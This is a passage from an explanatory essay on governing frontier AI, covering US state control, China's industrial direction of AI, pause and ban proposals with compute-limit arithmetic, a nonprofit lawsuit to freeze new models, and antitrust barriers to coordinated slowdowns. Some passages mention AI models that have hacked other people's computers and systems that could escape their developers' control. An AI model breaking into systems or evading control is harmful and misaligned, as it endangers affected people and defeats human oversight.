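The evidence for that claim is mixed. Thirty years of federal regulation didn't prevent the government from taking over the railways during the First World War, but it did return them to their owners in 1920. In June 2026, officials restricted Anthropic's models only ten days after the president set up a voluntary review. They withdrew the restrictions once the company fixed the problem and promised early access to future models, which is roughly what Cowen recommends.

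Kapoor and Narayanan would worry that officials who get a little control will want more. Leicht and Phillips-Robins's argument that unprepared governments overreact is closer to Cowen's view. Cowen's argument probably works only if the interference is useful for safety, because a government that only feels in control will discover in the first crisis that it can't do much.

### How China directs AI

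China's government sets goals for AI, finances companies that serve them and can punish companies that don't. In 2017 its cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. In August 2025 it set a target of more than 70% penetration for AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027. Ministries and local governments compete to meet such goals by offering grants, cheap land and computing power, though the plans don't give companies detailed orders.

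The state also invests directly. A national fund announced in 2024 raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for the chip industry, and another set up in January 2025 has 60 billion yuan for AI. In 2021 a state-backed firm acquired just 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, along with a seat on its board. The American government's stake in Intel is almost 10%, but it came without a board seat, so the size of a stake is a poor guide to how much control it gives.

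Chinese companies still make many of their own decisions. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and competes with Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai for customers, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted a single project for the United States. But the Chinese government can overrule any company. In November 2020 it stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares to the public two days before trading was due to begin, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised regulators. Chinese AI companies know this could happen to them, so the government can often get its way without giving an order.

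The state therefore has strong control over what AI companies may not do and partial control over what they develop. Its rules on AI services already forbid politically sensitive chatbots, but it can't make a company invent something by putting it in a plan.

### Pauses and bans

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause for six months before training anything more powerful than GPT-4, but they did not pause. In October 2025 it published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

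The prohibition could in principle end, but the statement doesn't define a broad consensus or give a way to measure public support. If 80% of experts were satisfied and 20% still expected a disaster, people could reasonably disagree about whether to lift the prohibition.

A law would also have to define what it banned. If it simply banned superintelligence, a developer couldn't be sure before training whether a model would count. A ban on recursive self-improvement would have a similar problem. Lorica asks whether the ban would cover an AI agent that runs experiments and selects the best results, which is a normal way to do research but also a step towards automating it.

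A limit on training compute is much easier to define and, at first, to check. An advanced chip can do about 10^15 operations a second and might achieve 40% of that in training. A run of 10^26 operations lasting 100 days would then need about 29,000 chips, which would use roughly as much electricity as 30,000 American homes. Inspectors could find a site that large. A group secretly using 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to do the same training.

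But if methods improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then two years later the secret group could reach the same ability in about 80 days. A government that wanted to maintain the ban would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research into better methods. Restricting that research would come close to the control of published research that Kapoor and Narayanan fear.

Under an international ban, rival countries would need a way to check on each other. Inspectors would have to know where the chips were and whether they were training a forbidden model or serving customers. One proposal is to build devices into the chips that report how people use them. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, says he gives roughly 25 to 30% odds to a good future with international agreements and verification of this kind.

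A pause by one country needs less verification, but rivals can carry on.

### Asking a court to stop development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit organisations asked a state court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. The nonprofits allege that the companies can't prevent the AI they build from causing catastrophic harm (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

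They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they want the court to find unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
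- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The hacking claim has the best evidence, because breaking into computers is already a crime and AI models have done it. But the companies can reply that they never intended the break-ins, and hacking laws usually apply to people who act knowingly. The AGI claim is weaker because no legislature has made developing AGI illegal. The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which could give the court another basis for acting.

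The complaint relies heavily on the executives' own warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future will go very badly. Such statements make it hard for a company to claim that nobody could have foreseen a disaster, but they don't prove that its conduct is unlawful.

A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. Swenson reports that the nonprofits claim they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so a court may at least hear the nonprofits' case.

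If the plaintiffs win, a judge could order something much narrower than a freeze, such as stronger isolation during dangerous tests, which would better fit the evidence of past break-ins. A complete halt would come through ordinary legal proceedings, with evidence and appeals, but a judge in one state would be making a decision that Congress has so far avoided, and the order wouldn't bind developers in China. The court had not ruled by mid-November.

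The threat of such an order may already have had some effect. In September Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny cites a Reuters report in which the company said it had paused training its most capable models after that filing and wouldn't resume until it had more safeguards.

### Why companies can't easily agree to slow down

A company that slows its AI development alone may lose customers to its rivals. Companies could avoid this by agreeing to slow down together, but American antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to release fewer models could look like an agreement to limit production. Customers would wait longer for better products, and the companies could keep charging for old ones.

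Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's rule that kept engineers from competing on price. The society had argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court replied that Congress had decided in favour of competition, and that the society couldn't defend its rule by arguing that competition was harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing was dangerous would be making much the same argument.

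A lawsuit already alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division made an illegal agreement to slow AI development, according to a CBS News report cited by Bot Mutiny. This suit is separate from the nonprofits' one. Swenson reports that some chief executives have publicly supported slowing down so that safety measures can catch up. But public support for a slowdown isn't usually an agreement, so the plaintiffs will need evidence that the companies made one.

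The law leaves room for less ambitious cooperation. Companies can report attacks to one another and share research on how to test models, as long as they don't use these exchanges to agree on prices or release dates. They can also lobby together for a law that would slow them all down. Lorica thinks short delays to finish safety tests are a reasonable compromise, but even these delays are legally safer if each company decides on its own or the government requires them.

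Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, but a broad exemption could let the largest companies agree on standards that smaller rivals couldn't meet. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government took a narrower approach by supervising an agreement among medical suppliers under a part of the Defense Production Act that protects participants from antitrust claims. A similar agreement for AI could specify which training runs it covered, let officials attend the meetings and expire after a few months.
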